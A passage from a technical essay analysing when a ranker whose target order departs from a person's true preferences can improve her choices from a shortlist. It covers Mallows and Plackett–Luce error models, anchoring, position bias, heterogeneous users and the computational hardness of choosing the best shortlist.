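This follows from the loss curve. If the largest relevant gap, the one between x_1 and x_j, is below the peak, then replacing x_i with x_j moves every comparison with a better item up the rising part of the curve. Comparisons with the other items can only get worse, so they don't offset this increase in loss.

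Lemma 2 is the corresponding result for the Mallows model. It guarantees that the swap hurts if

v_1 − v_i ≤ (v_i − v_j) · q_h^g / (1 − q_h^g), where g = j − i

Mistakes become rarer further down the true ranking, but only at a limited rate. Each step down multiplies the probability that an item wrongly beats a better one by at least q_h, so after g steps the human still makes the mistake at least q_h^g times as often. If x_j is enough worse than x_i, the greater loss of value from each mistake outweighs the drop in their number.

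The printed lemma uses the difference in places, j − i, where the formula above uses the difference in value, v_i − v_j. Song and colleagues repeat the error in their conference paper, but the proof gives the difference in value. The printed version cannot be right, because it contradicts Theorem 1. Suppose x_1 is worth 0.5, the other two items are worth nothing, and φ_h = 1. The right-hand side of the printed condition is then 0.58, which would mean that swapping x_2 and x_3 hurts, but Theorem 1 proves that swapping two worthless items helps. The printed condition also depends on the unit of value, so it would no longer hold if we measured the same values in cents instead of dollars.

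The other two lemmas give conditions under which the swap helps. They require some item x_a, better than x_i, to be worth many times as much as x_i. For the Mallows model, Lemma 3 states the requirement as

v_a / v_i ≥ [sum over r ≠ i, j of ψ_r] / [sum over r ≤ a of ψ_r · q_h^(j−r+1)] · 1 / (1 − q_h^(j−i+1))

The weights ψ_r again measure how much probability the swap moves in comparisons with x_r. The first fraction is smallest when most of that probability moves in comparisons with items at least as good as x_a, for example when the ranker agrees with the person about the top of the list. The last factor is smaller when x_i and x_j are far apart in her ranking, because she can tell them apart more easily.

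Lemma 5 does the same for the Plackett–Luce model. With P_r for the probability that she puts x_i above x_r, the condition is

v_a / v_i ≥ [sum over r ≠ i, j of ψ_r · P_r] / [sum over r ≤ a of ψ_r · P_r] · 2 / (1 − exp(−(v_i − v_j)/s))

Here the last factor depends on the difference in value between the swapped items, rather than on their places.

Both proofs add up what she gains with the new ranker by picking x_1, …, x_a more often, and subtract the full value of x_i each time she could have picked it. They leave out the value she gets when she ends up with x_j, and any gain from better choices among the remaining items, so their conditions are much stricter than they need to be.

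### How much the conditions miss

Song and colleagues illustrate Lemma 3 with four items worth 100, 2, 1 and 1 and a person with φ_h = 1. The ranker shows two of the first three items in its target, most often the first two. They compare the aligned target with x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4. Since neither ranker ever shows x_4, the only comparison that matters is the one with x_1, and the condition reduces to

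v_1 / v_2 ≥ 1 / (q_h³ · (1 − q_h²)) ≈ 23.2

The actual ratio is 50, so the misaligned ranker is better. The lemma guarantees this as long as x_2 is worth no more than 4.3. But the three-item threshold also applies here. With a highest value of 100 and a lowest of 1, the misaligned ranker remains better until x_2 is worth 1 + 0.42 · 99 ≈ 42.6, about ten times the lemma's limit.

For three items worth 1, t and 0 at φ_h = 1, Lemma 3 guarantees a benefit only if t is at most 0.04, and Lemma 2 guarantees harm only if t is at least 0.63. Neither lemma applies in between, and the actual switch from benefit to harm is at t = 0.42. The Plackett–Luce conditions also leave a wide gap. For values of 3, 2 and 0, the swap hurts whenever s is above 1.44, but Lemma 4 proves harm only when s is at least 2.36. Lemma 5 doesn't apply to these values at any s, because it requires the best item to be worth more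 than twice as much as x_2.

Part of the problem with Lemmas 3 and 5 is that they use ratios of values. In the Mallows model, if we add 100 to each value in the example, the person's choices and the difference between the two rankers stay the same, but v_1/v_2 falls from 50 to less than 2. A designer using either lemma should therefore first subtract the value of the worst item from all the others.

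Lemma 3 has a more serious problem when the person is very noisy. With values of 1, 0.05 and 0 and φ_h = 0.1, the lemma requires v_1/v_2 to be at least 7.4. The actual ratio is 20, so the swap should help. But it hurts, because v_2 = 0.05 is above the exact threshold of 0.035 at this accuracy. The proof overestimates how much more reliably a noisy person rejects x_3 than x_2, using a difference of 13.4 percentage points when the true difference is 1.7. With three items, the printed condition is safe only if φ_h is above about 0.42.

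### The person's accuracy

Song and colleagues summarise their results in a table of which ranker is better, given the person's accuracy and the positions of the two swapped items:

| Person | x_i is her top item | Both nearly top | Both below the top and far apart | Both at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or highly accurate | aligned | aligned | misaligned | misaligned |
| Highly noisy | aligned | aligned | aligned | misaligned |

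The first and last columns are Theorem 1 and hold without exception. The two in the middle are rules of thumb.

In the second column, "nearly top" must mean that x_i is close to x_1 compared with its distance from x_j, not just that both items have high values. Three films worth 10, 9 and 8 all have high values, but t is 0.5, the same as for films worth 10, 5 and 0. By the three-item threshold, a viewer with accuracy above 1.19 does better with the misaligned ranker in both cases.

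Replacing x_i with x_j can help only when the person's accuracy is intermediate. A person with φ_h = 0 picks from the shortlist at random, so she gets the average value of the items on it, while someone who never errs gets the highest value. The swap can't raise either value, whatever the items are worth. The third column suggests that a misaligned ranker is safer to use the more accurate the person is, but this pattern can't hold at the extremes.

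Four items worth 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 show this. The ranker has an accuracy of 0.5 and shows two items. The table gives the change in the person's expected utility when the target x_1, x_4, x_3, x_2 replaces the aligned one:

| Person's accuracy φ_h | Change |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 | +0.007 |
| 1 | +0.022 |
| 2 | +0.012 |
| 3 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −0.005 |

At φ_h = 4, the person no longer needs help to tell x_1 from the other items. However, this ranker is noisy enough to leave x_1 off the shortlist 27% of the time. She then wants x_2, which the misaligned ranker shows less often. The three-item formula has no such reversal, because the only shortlist without x_1 is {x_2, x_3}, and both rankers show it equally often.

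Lemma 3 reflects part of this pattern, since the value ratio it requires grows exponentially with φ_h. For three items and φ_h = 4, the lemma requires x_1 to be worth about 163,000 times as much as x_2. By the exact threshold, however, the misaligned ranker is better whenever x_2 is worth less than 96% of x_1.

In Song and colleagues' ten-item example, neither an aligned ranker nor a partly reversed one is better at every level of accuracy, even though the items and targets stay the same. The partly reversed ranker keeps the person's top five items in order and reverses the other five, giving the target x_1, …, x_5, x_10, …, x_6. This seems a sensible compromise, because it follows her ranking where the values are high and departs from it where they are low. Song and colleagues vary her accuracy and the rankers' accuracy from 0 to 1 and mark which of the two rankers leaves her better off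 than choosing alone. At some accuracies both do, at others neither does, and there is one region where only the partly reversed ranker helps her and another where only the aligned one does. The paper does not give the items' values for this example, so a designer cannot use it to work out where the boundaries would lie in practice.

### Simulations with falling values

Song and colleagues simulate the cases between nearly equal values and top-item recovery, using four items, a shortlist of two and exponentially falling values. In the first simulation, both parties follow the Mallows model with φ = 0.5. They plot the person's expected utility against the decay rate β, from 0.01 to 10, for the twelve targets that put x_1 first or second.

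When β is very small, the choice of ranker hardly matters because the items are worth nearly the same. At β = 0.01, the best item is worth only 3% more than the worst. As β rises, the aligned ranker performs best. At high values of β, almost all the value is in x_1, and every misaligned target that puts x_1 first beats the aligned one. The target x_1, x_4, x_3, x_2 then gives the highest utility, as Theorem 2 predicts for top-item recovery.

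This set-up is small enough to solve exactly, and the solution has a step missing from the summary above. The next table uses a scale on which the worst item is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. It leaves out two top-aligned targets, (x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4) and (x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2), because neither is best at any β.

| Decay rate β | Alone | x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4 (aligned) | x_1, x_2, x_4, x_3 | x_1, x_4, x_2, x_3 | x_1, x_4, x_3, x_2 |
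|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.651 | **0.686** | 0.683 | 0.663 | 0.645 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.599 | **0.602** | 0.599 | 0.587 |
| 1.5 | 0.521 | 0.558 | 0.563 | **0.567** | 0.561 |
| 3 | 0.469 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.529 | **0.532** |

The best target changes in stages, beginning at the bottom of the ranking. The aligned target is best up to β = 0.59. Above that, swapping the last two items is best until β = 1.20, when moving x_4 up to second place becomes better. Reversing everything below x_1 is best only above β = 2.27, where x_2 is worth about a tenth as much as x_1. At β = 0.3, this full reversal leaves the person worse off than having no ranker.

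The stage in which the aligned target is best also depends on the low accuracy Song and colleagues chose. If both parties have φ = 1, swapping the last two items already helps when the values are evenly spaced, and it keeps helping at every higher β. The gain is only about 0.002 for evenly spaced values, but it means the aligned ranker is never best for these four items at this accuracy. It could still be best for values with a different pattern, such as three good items followed by a bad one.

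The second simulation uses the Plackett–Luce model with a noise scale of 0.1 for both parties. Here the top-aligned targets start to outperform the others much sooner. They differ from each other by less than about 0.01 throughout, compared with up to about 0.03 in the Mallows simulation, and these differences disappear as β becomes large.

The large gains from full reversal disappear because changing the values also changes the errors. When x_1 is worth far more than everything else, a top-aligned ranker almost always shows it and the person almost always recognises it. The other three items are nearly worthless and nearly equal, so their order in the target no longer matters. In the Mallows simulation, by contrast, the person still confuses x_1 with x_2 37.8% of the time, however much more x_1 is worth, and a misaligned ranker can still help by not showing her x_2. The gains therefore depend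 on a confusion that becomes rare if people notice how much better their best option is.

Putting another item ahead of x_1 lowers the person's utility by at most about 0.1 in the Mallows simulation, but by as much as about 0.7 under Plackett–Luce errors. A ranker that puts x_2 first and x_1 second treats x_2 as the one outstanding item and, at a high β, can barely distinguish x_1 from the two items below it. So x_1 gets the remaining place on the shortlist only about a third of the time. Ordering the items below x_1 correctly adds less than 0.01 in this simulation, while a designer who misidentifies x_1 can lose most of the available value.

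## Which assumptions does the advantage of misalignment need?

The calculations so far fix the length of the shortlist and assume that the designer knows what the person wants. They also assume that the person's errors are independent of the ranker's, that she draws no conclusions from what she sees, and that the order on the screen doesn't affect her. Song and colleagues say that the assumption about order is almost certainly false in practice, and that designers rarely know what the paper's results for whole populations require them to know. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others.

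### Why show more than one item?

An error-free aligned ranker should show only x_1, so the advantage of misalignment depends on having a reason to show two items. The most obvious reason is that the ranker makes errors.

Take three items of which only x_1 has value. Both top-aligned targets put x_1 first with probability 1/Z_3, where Z_3 = 1 + q_a + q_a². With two items on the shortlist, the person picks x_1 with probability

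aligned target: [P(x_1 above x_2) + q_a · P(x_1 above x_3)] / Z_3

target x_1, x_3, x_2: [P(x_1 above x_3) + q_a · P(x_1 above x_2)] / Z_3

Two items beat one whenever the expression in square brackets is greater than 1. For a person with φ_h = 1, this requires φ_a to be below 1.14 with the aligned ranker and below 1.55 with the misaligned one. On her own, she finds x_1 66.5% of the time.

| Ranker's accuracy φ_a | Ranker's first item only | Two items, aligned | Two items, target x_1, x_3, x_2 |
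|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 74.0% |
| 1.3 | 74.2% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 81.7% |

With the aligned target, the human and the algorithm together do better than either alone when the algorithm's accuracy φ_a is between 0.74 and 1.14. With the misaligned target, they do so between 0.56 and 1.55. Misalignment more than doubles the width of this range. Above 1.55, the designer should show only one item, and the two targets are then equally good because they put x_1 first equally often.

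With more items, that upper limit can be very high. For ten items, showing two beats showing one until φ_a reaches about 7.3 with the best target, x_1, x_10, x_9, …, x_2, and about 1.2 with the aligned target. At φ_a = 3, the ranker puts x_1 first 95.0% of the time, which is the success rate with one item shown. Showing two lowers this rate to 73.5% with the aligned target but raises it to 99.7% with the best one. With the best target, the second item is usually x_10, which a person with φ_h = 1 almost never mistakes for x_1. She therefore almost always picks x_1 when the ranker puts it first, and can still pick it when the ranker puts it second.

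A ranker may also need to offer several items because it has incomplete information about what the person wants. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models a shopper who describes her preferences to an assistant and then searches its recommendations. Both steps take effort. She recognises the best item on the list without error, so the only drawback of a longer list is the extra time it takes to search. If the assistant draws its recommendations from its beliefs about her, the best arrangement often combines a partial description with several recommendations. In an example with 15 product features, the paper reports that the best list has 15 items.

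A long list has a second drawback when the shopper makes errors. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) models a person choosing among options that each serve a different possible goal. In that model, the best number of options grows roughly exponentially with how accurately the person chooses.

### What the designer has to know

The best target for recovering the top item, x_1, reverses the order of all the items below it, but the designer can get most of the gain without knowing the person's whole ranking. Suppose the designer knows only which of ten items is her favourite, puts it first in the target and arranges the other nine at random. With a shortlist of two and φ = 1 for both parties, the person finds x_1 80.9% of the time, compared with 67.9% under the aligned target and 86.3% under the full reversal. Knowing only the favourite therefore gives about 70% of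 the gain. A random order helps because, when only x_1 has value, the aligned target is the worst of all the targets that put x_1 first. If other items are also valuable, a random order can leave one she would have enjoyed off the shortlist.

The advantage of misalignment depends on the designer knowing the person's favourite. In the three-item example at φ = 1, suppose the designer sometimes confuses the person's top two items. Using the believed ranking as the target gives her 69.3% if the belief is right and 56.2% if it is wrong. Reversing the last two items of the believed ranking gives her 74.0% if the belief is right but 25.5% if it is wrong, because her real favourite then moves to the bottom. The reversal is worthwhile only if the designer is right more than about 87% of the time.

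One ranking from the person is not enough to reach that level, since she puts x_1 first only 66.5% of the time. If the designer treats that ranking as her true one, the person does worse with a ranker than without one. She finds x_1 63.5% of the time with a ranker that follows the observed ranking and 60.0% of the time with one that reverses its last two items.

The designer can't avoid the problem by having an aligned ranker show its first and last items. This rule would often show x_1 and x_3, but it drops the ranker's second item, which is x_1 24.5% of the time, while dropping the last item loses x_1 only 9.0% of the time. The person's success rate is 61.0%, again below the 66.5% she achieves alone. For a person with φ_h = 1, at every level of ranker accuracy, either she or the ranker does better alone than the two do together under this rule.

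No way of processing an aligned ranker's output can match the 74.0% success rate that the person gets with the misaligned ranker. Suppose that all six true orders are equally likely before anyone ranks the items, and that the only evidence is one ranking from the person and one from an aligned ranker, both with φ = 1. The best rule is then to choose the item most likely to be x_1 given both rankings. This succeeds 69.3% of the time, exactly as often as the person does with the ordinary shortlist of two.

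The extra 4.8 points come from a difference in what the two rankers can tell apart:

| Comparison | Person | Aligned ranker | Target x_1, x_3, x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 above x_2 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| x_1 above x_3 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 73.1% |

The misaligned ranker has the same φ as the aligned one, but it is better at the comparison the person finds hard and worse at the one she finds easy. This requires changing the ranker's target, not just swapping the last two items in an aligned ranker's output. To make that change, the designer needs information that distinguishes x_1 from x_2 better than the person can.

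This also casts doubt on Song and colleagues' suggestion that their results give users a reason to seek less personalisation at times, for instance by deleting cookies or browsing in incognito mode. A ranker with less information about a user is unlikely to end up with the one helpful target. In the three-item example, a target chosen at random gives the user 52.5%, well below what she achieves alone.

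### Anchoring

If the person sees the ranker's order before settling on her own, her errors may no longer be independent of the ranker's. Donahue and colleagues model this by adding a second centre to her Mallows distribution. Her ranking π has the distance

(1 − w) · d(true ranking, π) + w · d(ranker's realised ranking, π)

where d counts the pairs in opposite orders, and the anchoring weight w runs from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (she treats the ranker's order as the truth). In their random utility version, each item's average perceived value shifts towards the value that belongs to the place where the ranker put it.

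The formula can be interpreted one pair of items at a time. When the ranker has ordered two items correctly, the human's penalty for getting them wrong is unchanged. When the ranker has ordered them wrongly, her penalty is 1 − w for repeating the error and w for correcting it. Her effective accuracy on that comparison falls from φ_h to (1 − 2w) · φ_h. At w = 0.5, she has no tendency of her own to correct the ranker's errors, and above 0.5 she tends to copy them.

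Donahue and colleagues prove that with full anchoring, where the person copies the ranker's list with added errors, the pair finds x_1 less often than the ranker alone. This holds however accurate either party is, for any shortlist of at least two items that leaves something out. Their proof reuses the swap that turns each good event into its matching bad event. The swap removes at least one wrongly ordered pair from the ranker's ranking, which makes that ranking more likely. It changes the person's ranking in the same way, so the two rankings stay equally far apart and the probability of the person's ranking doesn't change. Each bad event is therefore more likely than its matching good event.

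The simulations of partial anchoring used five items and two equally accurate parties. The anchoring weights were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and each result was the average of ten trials of 50,000 simulated choices. The pair did better than either party alone only when the anchoring was fairly weak, the shortlist was short, or both. With strong anchoring, the best shortlist could be a single item. The random utility version with normal errors gave similar results.

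All these rankers were aligned. The same formula can show what anchoring does to the advantage of misalignment. For three items, a shortlist of two and φ = 1 for both parties, the person finds x_1 this often:

| Anchoring weight w | Aligned target | Target x_1, x_3, x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 74.0% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% | 70.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 55.2% |

Either party alone, free of anchoring, finds x_1 66.5% of the time. The aligned ranker stops improving on that rate when w passes about 0.22, and the misaligned one when w passes about 0.43. The misaligned ranker remains useful under more anchoring because its improvement is larger to begin with. But its advantage over the aligned ranker shrinks as w grows and disappears at w = 1, where only the ranker's placement of x_1 matters. The order of the other two items helps only if she uses some of her own judgement.

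### Shared information

Errors can also be correlated without anchoring when the person and the algorithm rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who estimates an unknown quantity from her own cues and an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate is also an average of cues, and the *overlap* is the share of those cues that she already has. She treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own cues (*correlation neglect*), so she counts the shared cues twice.

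If the overlap is below one half, the AI always improves her estimate. Above one half, a weak AI makes it worse. For example, if her own cues are together as informative as her prior knowledge, and she already has two thirds of the AI's cues, the AI makes her estimate worse when it has fewer than about 67% as many cues as she does. When it has more than about 111% as many, it is more accurate alone than combined with her. If the overlap is above three quarters, the two together never beat both her alone and the AI alone, whatever the AI's quality.

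These thresholds do not apply to picking an item from a shortlist, which is a different task from combining two estimates. However, Amin and colleagues advise designers to train AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know, and that advice does apply. The misaligned ranker in the three-item example does something similar when it separates x_1 from x_2 more reliably than the human can.

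Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a fully rational person can safely gain from an AI whose accuracy she doesn't know. If she knew its accuracy, any new information in its predictions would help her. Since she doesn't, she needs a rule that improves on her own judgement for every level of accuracy she considers possible. They prove that such a rule exists if the AI's predictions have at least some minimum relation to the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be more accurate, or she has to be less accurate, in proportion to the correlation.

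Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, OpenAI models from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They then tried prompts meant to make the models err differently from people, such as asking for contrarian reasoning. Of 12 combinations of prompt and task, only contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments made the correlation negative (−0.34). Combining those predictions with the human ones lowered the squared error by about 6%. Byun and Wilder conclude that models probably need to be trained to provide complementary information, since prompting is unreliable.

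Correlated forecasting errors make independence a poor default assumption, though they don't prove that people and rankers make the same mistakes about films or routes. Showing people an AI's answers seems to weaken independence further. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models on 3,957 questions about topics such as factual accuracy and unsafe AI behaviour. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models' errors. Groups of three raters working without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that the Sonnet model got wrong, compared with 20.6% when raters first saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. The candidates appeared in random order with the model's confidence hidden, so a preference for the top of the list cannot explain the drop. Each came with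 a short rationale, which may have drawn people towards the model's errors. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish that the assistance caused the difference.

### People who draw conclusions from the shortlist

The person in Song and colleagues' model orders the shortlist exactly as she would have without a ranker. A more sophisticated person might try to infer which items are better from the ranker's choice of shortlist. In the Mallows model, this doesn't help her if she sees an unordered set and initially considers every true ranking equally likely. Swapping two shortlisted items in the true ranking doesn't change the probability of that shortlist, because the set contains both. The shortlist is therefore no evidence about which of the two is better, and her own ranking remains her best guide. This holds for aligned and misaligned rankers,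 even if she knows exactly how the ranker works.

If the person also sees the ranker's order, an accurate ranker gives her a reason to defer to it. With φ_h = 1 and φ_a = 2, a person who ignores the order finds x_1 73.3% of the time with the aligned ranker and 81.7% of the time with a ranker whose target order is x_1, x_3, x_2. Someone who understands the aligned ranker should always take its first item, which is x_1 86.7% of the time.

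With the misaligned ranker, she can succeed even more often, 89.4% of the time. To do so, she takes its first item unless her own ranking puts that item last and the ranker's second item first, in which case she takes the second. That disagreement is good evidence of a ranker error, because when this ranker produces its target order, she disagrees in this way only if she has all three items backwards. The limit of φ_a = 1.55 found above therefore applies to people who ignore the ranker's order. Someone who reasons well can benefit from misalignment beyond that limit, but she has to know the ranker's accuracy and how its target differs from her own ranking, and few users of a film service or route planner know either.

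Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier analyse a chooser who reasons this way from the start. An employer sees a noisy ranking of all candidates for a job and whether each is free or already employed ("busy"). Better candidates are more likely to be busy, so being busy is a sign of quality, but a busy candidate is worth less to the employer because she may turn the job down. In the main model, one candidate is a star and the others are equally good.

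The employer should always choose either the highest-ranked free candidate or the highest-ranked busy one. Suppose only one candidate, the star, has any value, and being busy divides her value by 1.6. She is free with probability 10%, and each of the others is free with probability 40%, so the odds of being free are six times as high for an ordinary candidate as for the star. Dividing six by 1.6 gives 3.75, and because this is above 1, the employer should prefer busy candidates. The employer should even pass over a free top candidate for a busy one further down if the star is at most 3.75 times as likely to be in first place as in the busy candidate's place.

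In a Mallows ranking, that ratio grows by a factor of exp(φ) with each place. The employer should therefore look for a busy candidate among the first three at φ = 0.5 and among the first two at φ = 1. Above φ = 1.32, it should take the top candidate.

Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier prove that a more accurate ranking always benefits an employer who follows this kind of strategy. A person who ignores the ranker's order has no such guarantee, because a perfect aligned ranker can help her slightly less than a good one. Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier also prove that a more accurate ranking can make employers choose the top-ranked candidate less often, so a company that judges its ranker by clicks on the first result could wrongly conclude that an improvement had failed.

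### Position bias

Many people favour whatever comes first in a list, even when the order carries no information. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and AI agents chose among 48 songs in random order. Most of the AI models showed little bias towards particular positions, and the people showed more. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a field experiment on a platform for short-term jobs, found that the probability of a user marking a job as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points between the first and sixteenth positions. The order was not random, and working platforms tend to have good items near the top, so part of the fall may reflect the jobs themselves.

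Suppose the person in the three-item example has this bias, taking the first item on the list without thinking 30% of the time and otherwise choosing as before. Both parties have φ = 1.

| How the ranker lists its two items | Aligned target | Target x_1, x_3, x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 69.3% | 74.0% |
| 30% bias, in the ranker's own order | 68.5% | 71.8% |
| 30% bias, in random order | 62.2% | 65.5% |

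When the ranker lists the items in its own order, the advantage of misalignment shrinks in proportion to the position bias but never reverses. Both targets put x_1 first equally often, so picking the first item without thinking succeeds at the same rate with either. Listing the items in random order, a common way to remove position effects from an experiment, lowers the person's success rate by about six points here, because her unthinking choices then land on a random item instead of the ranker's best guess. If the ranker has φ_a = 2, its first item is right more often than her considered choice from either shortlist, so picking that item without thinking raises her success rate.

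The bias also makes mistakes about her favourite more harmful. If the target is x_2, x_1, x_3, the ranker lists x_1 first only 24.5% of the time, and a 30% bias lowers her success rate from 56.2% to 46.7%.

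## Which single ranker is best for people who want different things?

A designer who serves one person can build the ranker around that person's favourite item. Many users have different favourites, so a shortlist that is ideal for some may leave out the only item others want.

Take three items and a shortlist of two. The people no longer share a true ranking, so letters are clearer here than x_1, x_2 and x_3. Some people, the A fans, have the true ranking A, B, C. The rest, the B fans, have B, A, C. Everyone values only her favourite and has accuracy φ_h = 1. The table gives the chance that a person ends up with her favourite:

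| Shortlist | A fans | B fans | Average if 60% are A fans | Average if 90% are A fans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (she chooses alone) | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| A, B | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| A, C | 84.4% | 0% | 50.6% | 76.0% |
| B, C | 0% | 84.4% | 33.8% | 8.4% |

When 60% of people are A fans, showing A and B gives the best average result, and everyone does better than they would on their own. When 90% are A fans, showing A and C is best on average, because A fans no longer have to choose between A and B, which they find hard. But B fans, who would pick B two times out of three on their own, can't get it because it isn't shown. The best shortlist switches from A and B to A and C once the share of A fans passes 0.731/0.844 = 86.6%.

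Song and colleagues define two goals that conflict in cases like this. *Utilitarian welfare* is expected utility averaged over all types of people, weighted by how common each type is:

utilitarian welfare = p_1 · U_1 + p_2 · U_2 + … + p_n · U_n

Here p_i is the share of people of type i, and U_i is their expected utility with the ranker. A ranker achieves *uplift* if every type has strictly higher expected utility with it than alone. Unlike complementarity, uplift doesn't require the result to be better than the ranker's own first choice.

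The two goals also need different information. An average makes sense only if everyone's utility is on the same scale. If B were worth twice as much to a B fan as A is to an A fan, the best shortlist would change at 92.8% instead of 86.6%. Song and colleagues assume that all people are equally picky, so that everyone's best item is worth the same, as is everyone's second-best, and so on. They say this is probably false but that they need it to keep the problem tractable. Uplift compares each person only with herself, so it needs no common scale.

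### Why the best ranker for average utility makes no errors

Write W(S) for the utilitarian welfare when everyone sees the shortlist S. A ranker that errs shows different shortlists at different times, and its welfare is

sum over all shortlists S of P(the ranker shows S) · W(S)

This is a weighted average of the values W(S), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A ranker that always shows the best shortlist reaches that maximum. The result holds whatever the items are worth and however people err, as long as the ranker has no information about the individual it is serving. It also holds when the population is a single person. The designer then only has to choose which k items to show, because the order within the first k places, or below them, makes no difference.

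Errors can still raise welfare when the target ranking is bad. Song and colleagues give an example where the target is A, B, C, but only 1% of people see any value in A or B. An error-free ranker that shows two items would show A and B, which are worth nothing to the other 99%. Suppose these people have the true ranking C, A, B and accuracy φ_h = 1. If the ranker ordered the items at random, they would find C 52.5% of the time, which is better than never but worse than the 66.5% they would manage alone. Moving C up the target would help them much more than adding noise.

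The averaging argument also assumes that the ranker chooses a shortlist without asking the person anything. *When is Assortment Optimization Optimal?* (Ma, 2022) gives an example in which a shop earns more by asking buyers what they want and then choosing at random. The shop sells item A for 2 and items B, C and D for 1 each. There are six equally common types of buyer, each willing to buy exactly two of the items. Their lists, with the preferred item first, are BA, CA, DA, CB, DB and DC. No fixed selection of products earns more than 7/6 per buyer. But if each buyer names two items and receives one of them at random, the shop earns 7.5/6, because buyers who would accept A but prefer something cheaper now buy A half the time. The shop is maximising its revenue, not its customers' utility. Ma also proves that under several standard models of choice, including the one behind Plackett–Luce,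 no such scheme earns more than the best fixed selection.

### Why the best shortlist is hard to find

Song and colleagues prove that finding the shortlist with the highest utilitarian welfare is NP-hard, even if each person values only one item. They do so by turning a known NP-hard problem into a ranking problem. The known problem is to decide whether a network contains an *independent set* of k points, meaning k points with no two directly connected.

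The construction has one item and one type of person for each point in the network, with all types equally common. Each person's true ranking starts with her favourite, the item for her own point, followed by the items for neighbouring points, then many filler items that nobody wants, and finally the items for all other points. The proof sets the accuracy and the number of fillers so that she confuses her favourite with a neighbour's item almost half the time, but almost never with an item below the fillers.

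A shortlist of k items can include at most k people's favourites. If the corresponding points form an independent set, meaning no two are neighbours, all k people almost always pick correctly. If two of the points are neighbours, those two people each pick correctly only about half the time, so the total number of people who pick correctly falls by about one. A filler item also lowers the total by one. So nearly k people pick correctly from the best shortlist if and only if the network has an independent set of size k.

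The smallest interesting network has three points in a row, with A connected to B and B to C. For k = 2, the shortlist {A, C} serves two of the three types almost perfectly, so the average is about 2/3. With {A, B}, two types have to guess between the items, and the average falls to about 1/3. The best shortlist for a mixed population therefore collects popular favourites but avoids putting them together if their fans tend to confuse them.

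The problem is hard only if k grows with the number of items. If k is 3 and there are 100 items, there are only 161,700 shortlists, and a computer can evaluate all of them.

### Calculating what people will choose

Evaluating a shortlist requires the probability that a person would rank each of its items above the others. A short formula gives this probability for pairs, but for longer shortlists in the Mallows model, adding up the probabilities of all possible rankings quickly becomes infeasible.

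Desir, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Assortment Optimization Under the Mallows model*, solved this problem for shops choosing which products to stock. Song and colleagues adapt their dynamic programme, which builds up the answer from smaller cases. It relies on being able to generate a Mallows ranking by inserting items one at a time, from best to worst. The t-th item lands in place s of the ranking so far with probability q^(t−s)/Z_t, where Z_t is 1 + q + … + q^(t−1). After each insertion, the programme records only the highest shortlisted item and its place.

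For example, take the shortlist {x_1, x_3} from three items at φ = 1:

1. Insert x_1, which is in first place.
2. Insert x_2, which is not on the shortlist. It lands above x_1 with probability 26.9% and pushes x_1 into second place.
3. Insert x_3. It lands in first place with probability 9.0%, in second with 24.5% and in third with 66.5%. It therefore overtakes x_1 with probability 9.0% if x_1 is in first place and 33.5% if x_1 is in second.

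The probability that x_3 ranks above x_1 is 0.731 · 0.090 + 0.269 · 0.335 = 15.6%, which matches the pair formula. With m items, the programme needs at most m³ such entries, or 8,000 for twenty items.

This gives the welfare of any one shortlist. To find the best shortlist without trying them all, Song and colleagues write the problem as a *mixed-integer programme*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each item has a variable that is 1 if the item is on the shortlist and 0 if not, and the other variables are the probabilities from the dynamic programme. The programme repeats the probability equations for each type of person, but all types share the same m yes-or-no variables, so a more varied population does not add any. The version by Desir and colleagues had to guess one item on the shortlist and repeat the search for each possible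 guess. Song and colleagues remove the guess, which shortens the search by a factor of about m. Their printed programme omits the constraint that exactly k of the yes-or-no variables equal 1, which a designer would need to add.

They timed the programme in two settings, each with shortlists of 2, 4, 6 and 8 items:

| Items | Types of people | Slowest case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 70 | 2 | 40 seconds |
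| 20 | 1 to 720 | 170 seconds |

The 70-item case is impressive because there are 9.4 billion possible shortlists of eight, but it has only two types of people, whose rankings differ by a single swap. The 20-item case has at most 125,970 shortlists, so a computer could check every one. Neither test includes a population designed to be difficult, like the one in the hardness proof. For the retail problem, *Quasi-polynomial time approximation schemes for assortment optimization under Mallows-based rankings* (Rieger and Segev, 2024) presents methods that come within any chosen margin of the best selection, in time that grows only somewhat faster than a polynomial.

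### When everyone can gain

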